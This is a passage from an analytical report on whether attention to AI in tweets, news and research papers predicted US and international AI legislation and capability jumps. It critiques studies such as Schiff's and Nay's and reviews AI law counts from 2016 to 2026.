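The lists worked well on tweets, matching Schiff's own reading of 1,000 tweets from the public and 1,000 from Congress with F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.96. The lowest score was for ethics in public tweets, where the list missed 30% of the relevant ones. Schiff did not check the lists against newspaper articles in this way. A long article on any subject is likely to contain a word such as "growth" or "potential", so the frames do little to distinguish articles.

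Schiff acknowledges that people who add #AI to their tweets are probably younger, more educated and more often male than Americans in general, but argues that they are also more likely to contact their representatives. Relying on the hashtag also measures public attention more narrowly than congressional attention. Congressional tweets about self-driving cars, facial recognition or deepfakes counted as AI tweets without the hashtag, but public tweets about these subjects counted only if they included it.

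### Movement within the same week

Schiff's main method measures whether two groups' attention moves together within a week:

*y*(t) = *a* + *b* · *x*(t) + error(t)

Here *y* is the number of congressional tweets about AI in week *t*, and *x* is the number of public ones. Two series that both grow over three years can look related even if they aren't, so most of the models use changes from one week to the next. Schiff models the errors with ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which allows errors in one week to carry over into the next.

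A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets was associated with 1.49 more congressional tweets in the same week, a 22.4% increase over the weekly average of 6.66. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs and for each frame.

| Rise of one standard deviation in | Change in | All AI texts | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | Congressional tweets | 22.4% | 20.2% | 13.1% | 3.7% |
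| *Times* articles | Congressional tweets | 13.1% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congressional tweets | Public tweets | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Congressional tweets | *Times* articles | 8.5% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 1.2% |

The figures for AI texts overall and for innovation are all statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of those for ethics or competition are.

The 22.4% increase may be too high. It is based on an average of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, but Schiff's total of 1,477 over three years works out to about 9.5 a week, and Schiff doesn't explain the difference. With the higher average, 1.49 extra tweets would be an increase of 16%.

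Schiff reads the gap between 22.4% and 2.4% as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress. But a same-week correlation has no direction, and a gap like this can arise simply because one series is steadier than the other. In a simple regression, the percentage change in *y* that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in *x* is

100 · *r* · *s*(*y*)/*m*(*y*)

where *r* is the correlation between the two series, *s*(*y*) the standard deviation of *y*, and *m*(*y*) its average. Suppose the correlation is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 6 tweets a week for Congress and 3,000 for the public, whose average is 31,322. The formula then gives about 22.5% for Congress and 2.4% for the public, almost exactly the published figures, from one correlation with no direction at all. The standard deviations here are invented, but the published significance levels fit this explanation.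 They are nearly the same in both directions (*p* = 0.003 and *p* = 0.002), as they would be if both regressions were measuring the same correlation.

The data are too sparse to show whether members of Congress responded differently to different frames. Members posted only about two ethics tweets a week and less than one competition tweet. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the ethics effect of roughly −5% to 31%, which easily includes the 20.2% found for innovation. Schiff's conclusion that policymakers may listen to the public only when it discusses AI's economic side is therefore weakly supported.

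Schiff also estimated the effect on individual members and again found significant results only for AI overall and for innovation. But these estimates are inconsistent. A rise in public tweets was associated with 1.10 extra tweets a week across the whole of Congress but 5.45 across the 42 members who posted most about AI. These figures could both be right only if the other members had cut back sharply on such tweets, and they posted too little about AI to do that.

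### What earlier weeks add

To see whether any group's attention moved first, Schiff used vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each group's output from the recent output of all three groups, here over the previous two weeks. VAR extends the idea behind the Granger test to several series. Public attention explained about 9 to 10% of the variance in congressional attention, and the *Times* explained 4 to 5%. The other groups explained only 1 to 2% of the variance in public tweets or in *Times* articles.

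This is better evidence of direction than the same-week results, but some of the 9 to 10% may still come from movement within a single week. The usual method of dividing the variance credits same-week movement shared by two series to whichever series the analyst lists first, and Schiff doesn't give the order. The effects also shrank and were no longer significant when the models used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks before, which suggests that earlier weeks matter little.

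Even if the whole 10% came from earlier weeks, it would be of little use for forecasting. Removing 10% of the variance multiplies the typical error by

√(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.95

so a forecast of next week's congressional tweets would be about 5% less wrong. Schiff set out to explain influence, not to forecast, and fitted the models to all three years, so there is no out-of-sample test of even this small gain.

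The same-week association gives no useful lead time, because by the time the public's tweets for the week can be counted, members of Congress have already posted theirs. Public attention may have shifted a day or two before theirs within the week, but Schiff had to use weekly totals because members posted so little about AI.

The public and Congress may also have been reacting to the same events, such as a White House announcement. Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out such events, but thinks that few things would bring AI to the attention of Congress or the public except the media and each other. Public tweets and *Times* articles showed almost no same-week relationship, which counts against a single kind of event driving attention in the public, Congress and the *Times*. But a congressional hearing that AI professionals discuss and the *Times* ignores could still link the public's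 tweets with those of Congress.

The outcome is also only a count of tweets. A tweet doesn't commit a member to any action, and 1.49 extra tweets a week across both chambers could come from one senator. Schiff cites research showing that politicians' tweets cover much the same issues as their press releases and their work in parliament, so the counts may be a fair measure of what members say they care about, but they don't measure whether members drafted or voted for bills.

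### Forty-six other issues

An earlier study with far more data gives stronger evidence about who moves first. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used 651,116 tweets by members of the Congress that sat in 2013 and 2014. They compared these with tweets from 36 media outlets and four groups of users:

- The general public: about 25,000 randomly chosen US users.
- The attentive public: 10,000 users who followed at least one of five major news outlets.
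- Republican supporters and Democratic supporters: 10,000 users for each party, who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none of the other party's.

The researchers used LDA to find 100 topics in the members' tweets. They removed topics that had nothing to do with policy, such as Valentine's Day, and merged duplicates in which the two parties used different words for the same dispute. This left 46 political issues, which included gun violence, the minimum wage and student debt but not AI.

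Members posted about 900 tweets a day in total, enough for a daily analysis. The researchers' vector autoregression (VAR) model predicted each group's attention to an issue from every group's attention to it over the previous seven days, including the media's. They calculated what would follow if a group that had been ignoring an issue gave it 10% of its attention for one day. The figures below are the extra attention from members of Congress, in percentage points, added up over 15 days.

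| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

The effect in the opposite direction was smaller. When Republicans in Congress shifted their attention by the same amount, their supporters' attention rose by 1.25 points. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators are more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, and that they respond most to their own supporters. They also found that media attention predicted every group's later attention better than the groups' attention predicted the media's, so the press often moved first.

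The comparison favours the public in one respect, because it assumes shifts of equal size. Members of Congress give political issues far more of their attention than ordinary users do, so they make large shifts more often. A 10-point jump among the general public would be very unusual. The researchers also acknowledge that the model can't exclude unrecorded causes, though the daily data make it easier to see which group moved first.

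Schiff describes the study differently, saying it found across 100 policy topics that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities, and that the AI result contradicts this finding. The researchers started with 100 topics but narrowed them to 46 issues. Their estimates for the general public are small but positive, which they call "weak support" for the idea that Congress follows the average citizen. Their main finding was that members of Congress do follow the public, especially its more partisan and attentive parts.

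The two studies also disagree less than Schiff suggests, because they define the public differently. People who tweet with #AI are closer to the attentive public than to a random sample of users, and Schiff describes them as having heightened interest in AI. Both studies therefore link legislators' attention to that of people who already care about an issue. Schiff didn't separate the public by party, so it is unknown whether members responded mainly to their own supporters on AI.

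### After ChatGPT

No published study appears to have repeated Schiff's test on Congress with data from after 2022, so it is unclear whether the pattern held once AI became widely discussed. Later research mostly describes what legislators say about AI, without testing whose attention changed first.

Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, analysed debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after OpenAI released ChatGPT, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that news coverage changed at about the same time, with business leaders and experts becoming more prominent and more focus on AI-generated text. This is the shared-event problem on a large scale, since one product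 release affected both newspapers and four legislatures. A test like Schiff's that included those months could find a strong association between attention to AI in the news and in Congress even if neither had influenced the other.

More talk about AI doesn't necessarily mean new ideas. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. Counting mentions would have detected the surge in debate, but not that members were still making familiar arguments.

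Competition with China has become much more prominent in Congress's discussions of AI. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by a think-tank analyst who had testified at three hearings on AI, calls it the dominant congressional concern about AI. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that both parties like to invoke the race but use it to justify very different policies, so counting mentions of it would not help predict which bills either party will support.

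A forecaster relying on public tweets from 2017 to 2019 would have had little reason to expect this. Only 4% of them mentioned competition, and the same-week test found no significant link with Congress. But in Congress's own tweets about AI, the competition frame grew from almost none at the start of 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. Ethics, which helped drive the surge after ChatGPT, rose from almost none to about half of Congress's tweets about AI, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of public tweets. For both frames, a momentum baseline built on Congress's own tweets would have been a better guide than public tweets, though two frames judged in hindsight are weak evidence.

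Experts might be a better early signal than the public. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), concluded that experts were still the main influence on the emerging US agenda. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reached the preliminary conclusion that academics led the debate in Sweden while politicians said relatively little. Its evidence comes from newspaper opinion pieces, which academics often write, so it may exaggerate their role. Neither study shows that expert writing predicts what legislators will do next.

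The growing partisanship of AI may also change whose attention matters. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across parties for early AI regulation, but argue that opportunities for cooperation have since narrowed. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, and state politics may differ from national politics. If Congress is moving the same way, the results of Barberá and colleagues suggest that members will increasingly follow their own supporters on AI. A single count of public tweets would then hide the signal, because rising interest among one party's supporters could cancel out falling interest among the other's.

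## From attention to AI laws, 2016 to 2026

Lawmakers' attention to AI has grown steeply since 2016, and so has the number of AI laws. This parallel growth doesn't by itself show that attention is an early sign of legislation. A member of Congress can post about AI in a minute, but a law needs an agreed text, a majority and usually an executive's signature, and most bills never become law.

### What policy research expects

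In the early 1990s the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes the slow periods to negative feedback, in which each push for change meets resistance, and the abrupt ones to positive feedback, in which one change encourages the next. If this is right, a rise in attention can have no effect on policy for years and then a large one, so attention alone is hard to use to forecast when a law will pass.

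John Kingdon, another political scientist, treated attention as only one of several conditions for change. Officials must recognise a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and the political situation must favour action. When these conditions coincide, a "policy window" opens, often briefly. Counts of speeches or articles measure, at best, the first condition.

It also matters whose attention has risen. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) distinguishes the public's agenda from that of policymakers. *Braking for Immigrants?* (Schuck, 2025), a master's thesis, gives an example of how far the two can diverge. US television coverage of "family separation", the government's removal of migrant children from their parents at the southern border, rose from less than 30 seconds to an average of 16 minutes in June 2018. President Trump ended the policy by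 executive order, but the bills that members of Congress proposed in response stalled early, and Congress passed no immigration bill that year. A forecaster who had counted the coverage could have correctly predicted a policy change but wrongly expected Congress to legislate.

News can also follow policy. *Media Reflect*, a study of US defence, welfare and health budgets, concludes that the media largely reflect policy.

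### Concentrated news and federal laws

Sheshadri and Singh (2019), in *The public and legislative impact of hyperconcentrated topic news*, tested whether bursts of news come before laws. They call news hyperconcentrated when many articles cover a subject and closely resemble one another. They collected articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* and represented each as a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. For each year, they calculated the median similarity across all pairs of articles.

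Surveillance is one of the clearest cases. The number of articles on it rose by 282% in 2013, and 31 of the 48 were mainly about Edward Snowden's disclosures of secret US surveillance programmes. Congress passed the Freedom Act in response to those disclosures in 2015.

Among laws from 1991 to 2016, Sheshadri and Singh found eight such cases, seven American and one British. In all eight, the news measures Granger-caused legislative activity at the 5% level. When they replaced news with mentions of the subject in the Democratic and Republican party platforms, they found no significant results.

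Eight out of eight is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers started from laws that had passed, then kept the subjects for which their data suggested a burst of news. The sample therefore leaves out subjects like family separation, where a burst of news led to no law, just as the samples of technologies chosen after they had spread left out the failures. It also leaves out laws that passed without a burst, so it can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

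The series are also very short, with one value per year and only three years of data before the law for abortion and twelve for surveillance. For children's online privacy, Sheshadri and Singh used each year's number of related press statements from the Federal Trade Commission, but assigned a value of 10 to 1998, the year Congress passed the main law. The 10 is arbitrary, and the test result may depend on it. News volume and similarity also peaked in 1998, so some of the coverage was probably about the law itself.

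The comparison with party platforms favored news coverage. The parties publish platforms every four years, and Sheshadri and Singh filled the gaps with straight lines, which can't show a burst. Neither party's platforms mentioned cyberbullying, drones or children's privacy. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out legislation influencing news coverage or account for most other possible causes. Their study is better read as eight examples of coverage rising before or alongside legislation than as a test of whether coverage can forecast it.

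### Coverage that slows bills down

Wolfe (2012) asked whether media attention makes bills pass faster or slower. The study covered the laws passed by the 2005–06 Congress and used event history analysis to estimate how a bill's chance of passing changes while it waits. With other factors held constant, bills with more coverage took longer to pass. For heavily covered bills, the effect faded over time. Wolfe argues that coverage slows bills by drawing in new participants with their own views of what the problem is, which leaves more to settle.

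This is compatible with the idea that attention helps put a subject on the agenda. The same coverage could persuade members to write a bill and then make the bill harder to agree on. Every bill in the study eventually passed, so the result is about how quickly bills pass and doesn't show whether coverage makes passage more or less likely.

Schuck's thesis included failed bills as well. It followed 1,595 immigration bills from 2009 to 2020, of which 24 became law, and compared them with the number of seconds that CNN, Fox and MSNBC spent on the subject. The thesis used a Cox model:

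*h*(*t*) = *h*(0, *t*) · exp(*b*1 · *x*1 + *b*2 · *x*2)

Here *h*(*t*) is the chance that a bill still pending at time *t* passes at that moment, and *h*(0, *t*) is the same chance for a bill with no coverage. The variable *x*1 is general immigration coverage, and *x*2 is coverage that used the phrase "illegal immigration". General coverage made no significant difference. Each extra second of "illegal immigration" coverage multiplied the chance of passage by 0.9987.

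Schuck calls this effect small, but it applies to every second. An extra 100 seconds would multiply the chance by

0.9987^100 ≈ 0.88

which is a reduction of 12%. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval running from 1% to 22%, because the model included only 20 bills that passed. Coverage also seems to have accumulated while a bill was pending, since the bill with the most coverage had been in Congress for 675 days. Slow bills may therefore have had more coverage simply because they were slow. Even so, the thesis gives a forecaster some reason to doubt that more coverage always improves a bill's chances, and to look at how the coverage describes the subject.

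### Forecasting a bill from its text

Once a bill exists, its text allows a more direct forecast. In *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, Nay (2017) forecast whether each of the 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015 would become law, as 2,513 did. For each two-year Congress, Nay trained the system only on earlier ones, so the test was out-of-sample.

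Nay trained one language model on successful bills and another on failed ones. Both scored each sentence *s* of a new bill, and Bayes' rule turned the two scores into a probability:

*P*(law | *s*) = *p* · *P*(*s* | law)/[*p* · *P*(*s* | law) + (1 − *p*) · *P*(*s* | failure)]

Here *p* is the share of earlier bills from the same chamber that became law. If *p* is 4% and a sentence is three times as probable under the model of successful bills as under the model of failed ones, the result is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.96), or 11%. The bill's forecast is the average of its sentences' results. Nay compared this forecast with one based on context, such as the sponsor's party and seniority and the number of co-sponsors.

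| Information used | AUC at introduction | AUC with latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Context | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.96 |

At introduction, knowing who supported a bill was more useful than knowing its contents. Adding the text to the context raised the AUC by only 0.02. The scores for the latest versions are much higher, but they are less useful for early warning because a revised text is itself a sign that a bill is advancing. The text of 87% of bills never changes because the bills make no further progress.

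The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, shows another difficulty with forecasting from early text. It began as a short bill about housing tax rules for members of the armed services, and Congress later replaced the contents with 906 pages on health care. Nay's system gave the original a 23% chance of becoming law and the final version 60%. A search of newly introduced bills for health reform would have missed it. AI provisions can similarly become law inside large bills on other subjects.

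Nay did not test whether public attention would have improved the forecasts. Such a test would need to include the sponsor's party and position as a baseline, since the results show that these already predict a good deal.

### Attention and AI laws in numbers

The most widely used figures on AI legislation come from the AI Index, the yearly report of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The table combines figures from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*. A dash means neither report's text gives a comparable number.

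| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI, 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| US federal regulations mentioning AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| National AI laws, 116 countries and territories | over 40 | 30 | 40 | – |
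| National AI laws, G20 countries, new method | – | – | – | 11 |

Most of these numbers come from searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence", and what they measure depends on how each count is made. The first row counts each legislative session once, so a session with one passing reference adds as much as one spent entirely on AI. The witness count is stricter because it covers only hearings with AI as their main subject, but it depends on how many people each committee invites. Witnesses made 425 appearances at 107 hearings between 2017 and 2025, or about four per hearing.

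A law can contain the phrase without being mainly about AI. The 2025 report's examples include a Massachusetts law that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, including $25 million for AI, and a French law on access to cultural works that names AI as a tool for detecting piracy. Counting laws can also understate the amount of AI legislation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) notes that the US defence authorisation act contains several AI provisions but counts as one law.

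In 2026 Stanford HAI changed how it counts national AI laws. An automated browser now searches official websites for several terms, including "machine learning" and "algorithm", a language model screens each document for relevance, and people check the results. The new count covers only the G20. These changes have a large effect on the counts for individual countries.

| Country | Old method, laws from 2016 to 2024 | New method, laws from 2016 to 2025 |
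|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers a year more than the previous year's page but shows lower totals for the US, Russia and China. Because the two pages have almost the same title, a reader could join them into one series and mistake the change from 40 laws in 2024 to 11 in 2025 for a collapse in lawmaking.

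The measured growth in state AI laws also depends on the source. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, reports 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, an increase of 45%. Stanford HAI's figures for the same years are 131 and 150, an increase of 15%. The two counts aren't fully independent, because Stanford HAI adds laws from MultiState's list that its own search misses.

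### Why a shared upward trend proves little

The 2025 report plots countries' mentions of AI from 2016 to 2024 against their AI laws and finds that countries with more mentions generally passed more laws. But it compares totals for the same nine years, so it doesn't show that the discussion came first. There are also large exceptions. Spain had the most mentions, at 1,200, but only 11 laws. Ireland had 659 mentions and is not among the 15 places with the most laws. Belgium, Portugal and Russia passed many more laws than their mentions would suggest.

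Trends over time are no better evidence, because two rising series can look related even when they aren't. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares have a correlation of 0.97. Schiff mostly used weekly changes for this reason. Yearly changes in the AI figures would be a better test, but nine years give only eight changes, and with eight pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

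The few available year-to-year changes show no simple relationship between attention and laws. The number of congressional witnesses rose sevenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In the same year, the number of national AI laws worldwide fell from its 2022 record to 30, then rose to 40 in 2024. Laws may follow attention after a year or two, but with so few years of data, some choice of delay will fit almost any pattern.

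A small exercise shows how little a single success would mean. At the end of 2024, a forecaster who wanted to predict the number of state AI laws in 2025 could have used any of these rules:

| Rule | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Same number as in 2024 | 131 |
| Growth at the same rate as legislative mentions (21.3%) | 159 |
| Same increase as in 2024 | 213 |
| Same growth rate as in 2024 | 350 |
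| Actual number | 150 |

The attention rule came closest, and both momentum rules gave forecasts that were far too high. But the mentions came from national parliaments, led by Spain, Ireland and Australia, so there is little reason to expect them to predict laws in Texas or Maryland. The attention rule would also have failed a year earlier if mentions had grown at a similar rate, because state laws increased by 167% in 2024.

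Bill introductions are a more direct sign of what state legislators are working on. By MultiState's count, they rose from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025. Laws rose from 99 to 144, and the share of bills that became law fell from 15.6% to 11.9%. A forecast that laws would rise in proportion to bills would have given 189, an error of 45, which is the same size as the error from forecasting no change.

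State laws aren't independent events, either. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, and CNTR, a university research centre, observe that AI proposals often borrow and refine language from one another (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). If ten states copy one bill, the count rises by ten from a single idea. Such copying is a problem for statistical tests, but it can help a forecaster, because a law in one state may be a good predictor of similar laws elsewhere. Before 2024, five states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Another 12 followed in 2024 according to the full AI Index, or 15 according to its online summary, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025).

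The laws that passed were also narrower than the debate might suggest. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require:

| Main effect | Laws |
|---|---|
| Restrict particular uses, mostly deepfakes | 67 |
| Place specific duties on private developers or users of AI systems | 28 |
| Contain no mandates, such as laws creating study groups | 27 |
| Regulate only the public sector's use of AI | 22 |

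An AI company worried about new obligations would care mostly about the 28 laws in the second row, which make up 2.3% of the bills introduced that year. Many of them concern a single profession or use.

### The EU AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law of the period, but it isn't in the totals above because the AI Index counts the laws of individual countries. Italy's 2025 law, which complements the act, is included.

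The European Parliament was already debating AI in 2020, as the study by Goldmann and Plümer mentioned earlier shows, so the attention that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't explain why the EU took up the subject. The act, which dates from 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. That attention could explain these rules only if they entered the drafts after the release.

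The surge in mentions would not be a very useful early sign of the rules, whichever came first. If the drafters had already covered general-purpose models before November 2022, the surge came too late to be an early sign of the rules, although it may have influenced their final form. If they added the models afterwards, the surge came first, but both the surge and the rules were responses to a public product release. A forecaster who knew about that release and the bill already under negotiation would have learned little more from counting mentions. Yearly totals can't show which order is right, so finding out requires comparing successive drafts of the bill.

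The lead time also depends on which event counts as the outcome. The first bans took effect in February 2025, 26 months after ChatGPT's release, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, after 32 months. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply. A first draft had appeared in November 2024, so by then anyone could read what companies would have to do in the act and the draft code.

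### High attention in Congress

The US Congress has given AI a lot of attention without passing a comprehensive law. Besides the increase in witnesses, mentions of AI in committee reports rose by 84% between the 2021–22 and 2023–24 Congresses. But of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024, four passed, or 1.8%. That is lower than the roughly 4% of all bills that became law in Nay's data, though the comparison is rough because Nay followed bills through a full two-year Congress.

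The few successes tended to be narrow. In May 2025 Congress enacted the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. General AI governance drew 113 hearing witnesses between 2017 and 2025, more than any other subject, but led to no comparable law.

Kingdon's conditions help explain the difference. Members of both parties could recognise the harm of such images, and the remedy was specific. For AI in general, they recognised many problems but didn't agree on a proposal. However, this explanation is easy to give afterwards. To forecast with it, someone would have to judge each bill's proposal and political support in advance.

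Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which was part of a major spending bill until the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025. If the ban had become law, a forecaster who expected high attention to produce a federal AI law would technically have been right, even though the law would have blocked rules instead of creating them.

### California's second attempt

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test the most advanced AI models for safety before release and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over harm. He objected that its standards were excessive. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

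Counting AI laws doesn't show this change. California passed 22 AI laws in 2024, when SB 1047 was vetoed, and 20 in 2025, when the state enacted SB 53, its most prominent AI safety law. A forecaster who took the attention to SB 1047 as a sign that it would become law in 2024 would also have been wrong.

A report published in June 2025, between the two bills, was more informative. In it, experts commissioned by Newsom warned of "irreversible harms" from AI and proposed frameworks for safety, transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53 followed this outline closely a little over three months later. The report gave early notice of the law because it showed what kind of bill Newsom, who held the veto, might accept. One case chosen in hindsight can't establish a rule, but it suggests that a forecaster could learn more by reading a few documents from people with decisive power than by counting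 many from everyone else.

The first version of Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act drew much attention because it was unusually broad. Legislators removed most of its duties for private companies before passing it in 2025. An index that records only whether a bill passed would score the much weaker final version the same as if the original had passed.

### Attention and the direction of policy

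The clearest test of whether attention predicts the direction of policy came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on safe AI and told agencies to remove barriers to American AI leadership. The number of federal AI regulations went from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025. The 2025 count includes both the order to remove barriers and a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models that the Biden administration issued in January and the Trump administration rescinded in May.

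The agencies issuing the regulations did change. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the most in 2024, with 14, whereas the Executive Office of the President issued 28 in 2025. But this shift came at the same time as the new policy, so it couldn't have helped predict that policy. The mix of witnesses at congressional hearings also changed only when the policy did. Industry's share rose to 37% in the Congress that began in January 2025, after staying at 27 or 28% in the previous two.

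Counting issue frames instead of mentions would have pointed away from the later shift toward deregulation. In Schiff's data on Congress, the ethics frame was well ahead of the international competition frame by the end of 2019, which would have suggested protective rules more than deregulation. The shift depended heavily on who won the 2024 presidential election, which no count of AI texts was designed to predict.

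States took different approaches to AI. Montana passed a law in 2025 that limits government restrictions on the private use of computing, including AI, while Utah regulated mental-health chatbots. A count of AI laws would include both. Colorado postponed the main duties of its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination until mid-2026 because legislators wanted more time to consider changes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. A forecast of the number of state laws would therefore not show how many would impose duties or how many would remain in force.

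In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. An index that included EU legislation would count the amendment as one more AI law, even though its main effect for many companies was to delay their new duties.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and take control in January 2027. Nay found that a bill has a much better chance if its sponsor belongs to the majority party. If that still holds, Democrats' AI bills will have better prospects of passing Congress in 2027 than in 2026, even if the number of speeches and articles about AI stays the same. The bills will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

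## What public texts showed before sudden jumps in AI capability

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a few months' notice of the release would have helped the drafters more than a later count of articles about it. Forecasters would like such notice of any capability jump, meaning a large improvement in AI systems' abilities over a few months. We can check what a careful reader of public texts could have known beforehand in three episodes: the path from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, the arrival of reasoning models, and the advances in hacking and mathematics in 2026.

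### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Research on language models was already growing well before either date. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) found 5,752 publications on the subject in Web of Science, an index of academic literature, and the number rose steadily over the period.

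A momentum baseline would have correctly forecast a rise in the number of papers, but not what the models could do by 2022 or how quickly the public would adopt them. The search also matched every paper that mentioned BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers adapted to tasks such as answering questions about a text. It therefore counted papers on BERT and GPT-3 equally, although ChatGPT came from the GPT models.

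News readers might even have concluded that interest in AI had peaked. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* cites a study by Nguyen and Hekman of four British and American outlets. They found that coverage of AI had declined since 2018 and proposed that year as the peak of a "hype cycle".

The surge in attention to AI came after ChatGPT's release. On 18 popular news sites, articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month in the six months before the release to 842 a month in the six months after. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the count relies on articles found through Google, which may favour recent pages. But *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found a similar rise in headlines about ChatGPT and AI, from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023. Google searches for "AI" also jumped immediately after the launch.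 Researchers reacted quickly too, although they could not have written about ChatGPT before it existed. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (2023) counted 194 arXiv papers that mentioned it by 1 April 2023.

News coverage followed public access to the technology more closely than it followed capability. GPT-3 could already write fluent text in 2020 with little or no task-specific training. Paluch (2026) points out in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* that GPT-3 at first circulated mainly among specialists, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT. The surge in news came shortly after consumers started using the technology, but about 30 months after language models had become this capable.

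### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, examined what researchers wrote in the years before these releases and just after them. They collected papers from four AI-related sections of arXiv and counted those with at least one of 90 language-model keywords in the title or abstract.

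| Period | Papers collected | With a language-model keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52,642 | 5,726 | 10.9% |
| 2023 | 66,179 | 13,361 | 20.2% |
| 2024 | 85,645 | 27,700 | 32.3% |
| January to March 2025 | 22,791 | 8,688 | 38.1% |

The share rose throughout, and the yearly figures show nothing unusual about the months before o1. Nobody could have run this exact count in 2022, because the researchers drew their keywords from papers across the whole period.

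The papers' subjects are more informative than their number. Kostikova and colleagues used a language model to find 14,648 papers that discussed the limitations of language models in some depth, then grouped them by limitation. Among papers from leading conferences, reasoning was the largest group, at 26% or 36% depending on the grouping method. Many researchers were already writing about the limits of models' reasoning shortly before it improved.

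But a forecaster would have had trouble using this. The papers described reasoning as a weakness, and many papers on a weakness can mean that researchers are close to overcoming it or that they are stuck. Generalisation, hallucination (stating false things as fact), bias and security were also prominent, and a forecaster could not have told from the counts which would improve first.

A method that looked for rising topics would have done worse, because reasoning was not among the topics that gained most. On arXiv, attention to limitations shifted towards security risks, alignment, hallucination, editing a model's stored knowledge, and multimodal systems. The mix of topics in the conference papers stayed fairly stable. The surge in conference papers labelled "reasoning", described earlier, came in 2025, after o1's release.

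A single news report gave a better warning than any of these counts. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing new reasoning technology under the code name "Strawberry", which OpenAI released two months later as o1. The report would have been one article among thousands in a count of that month's AI coverage.

### Hacking and mathematics in 2026

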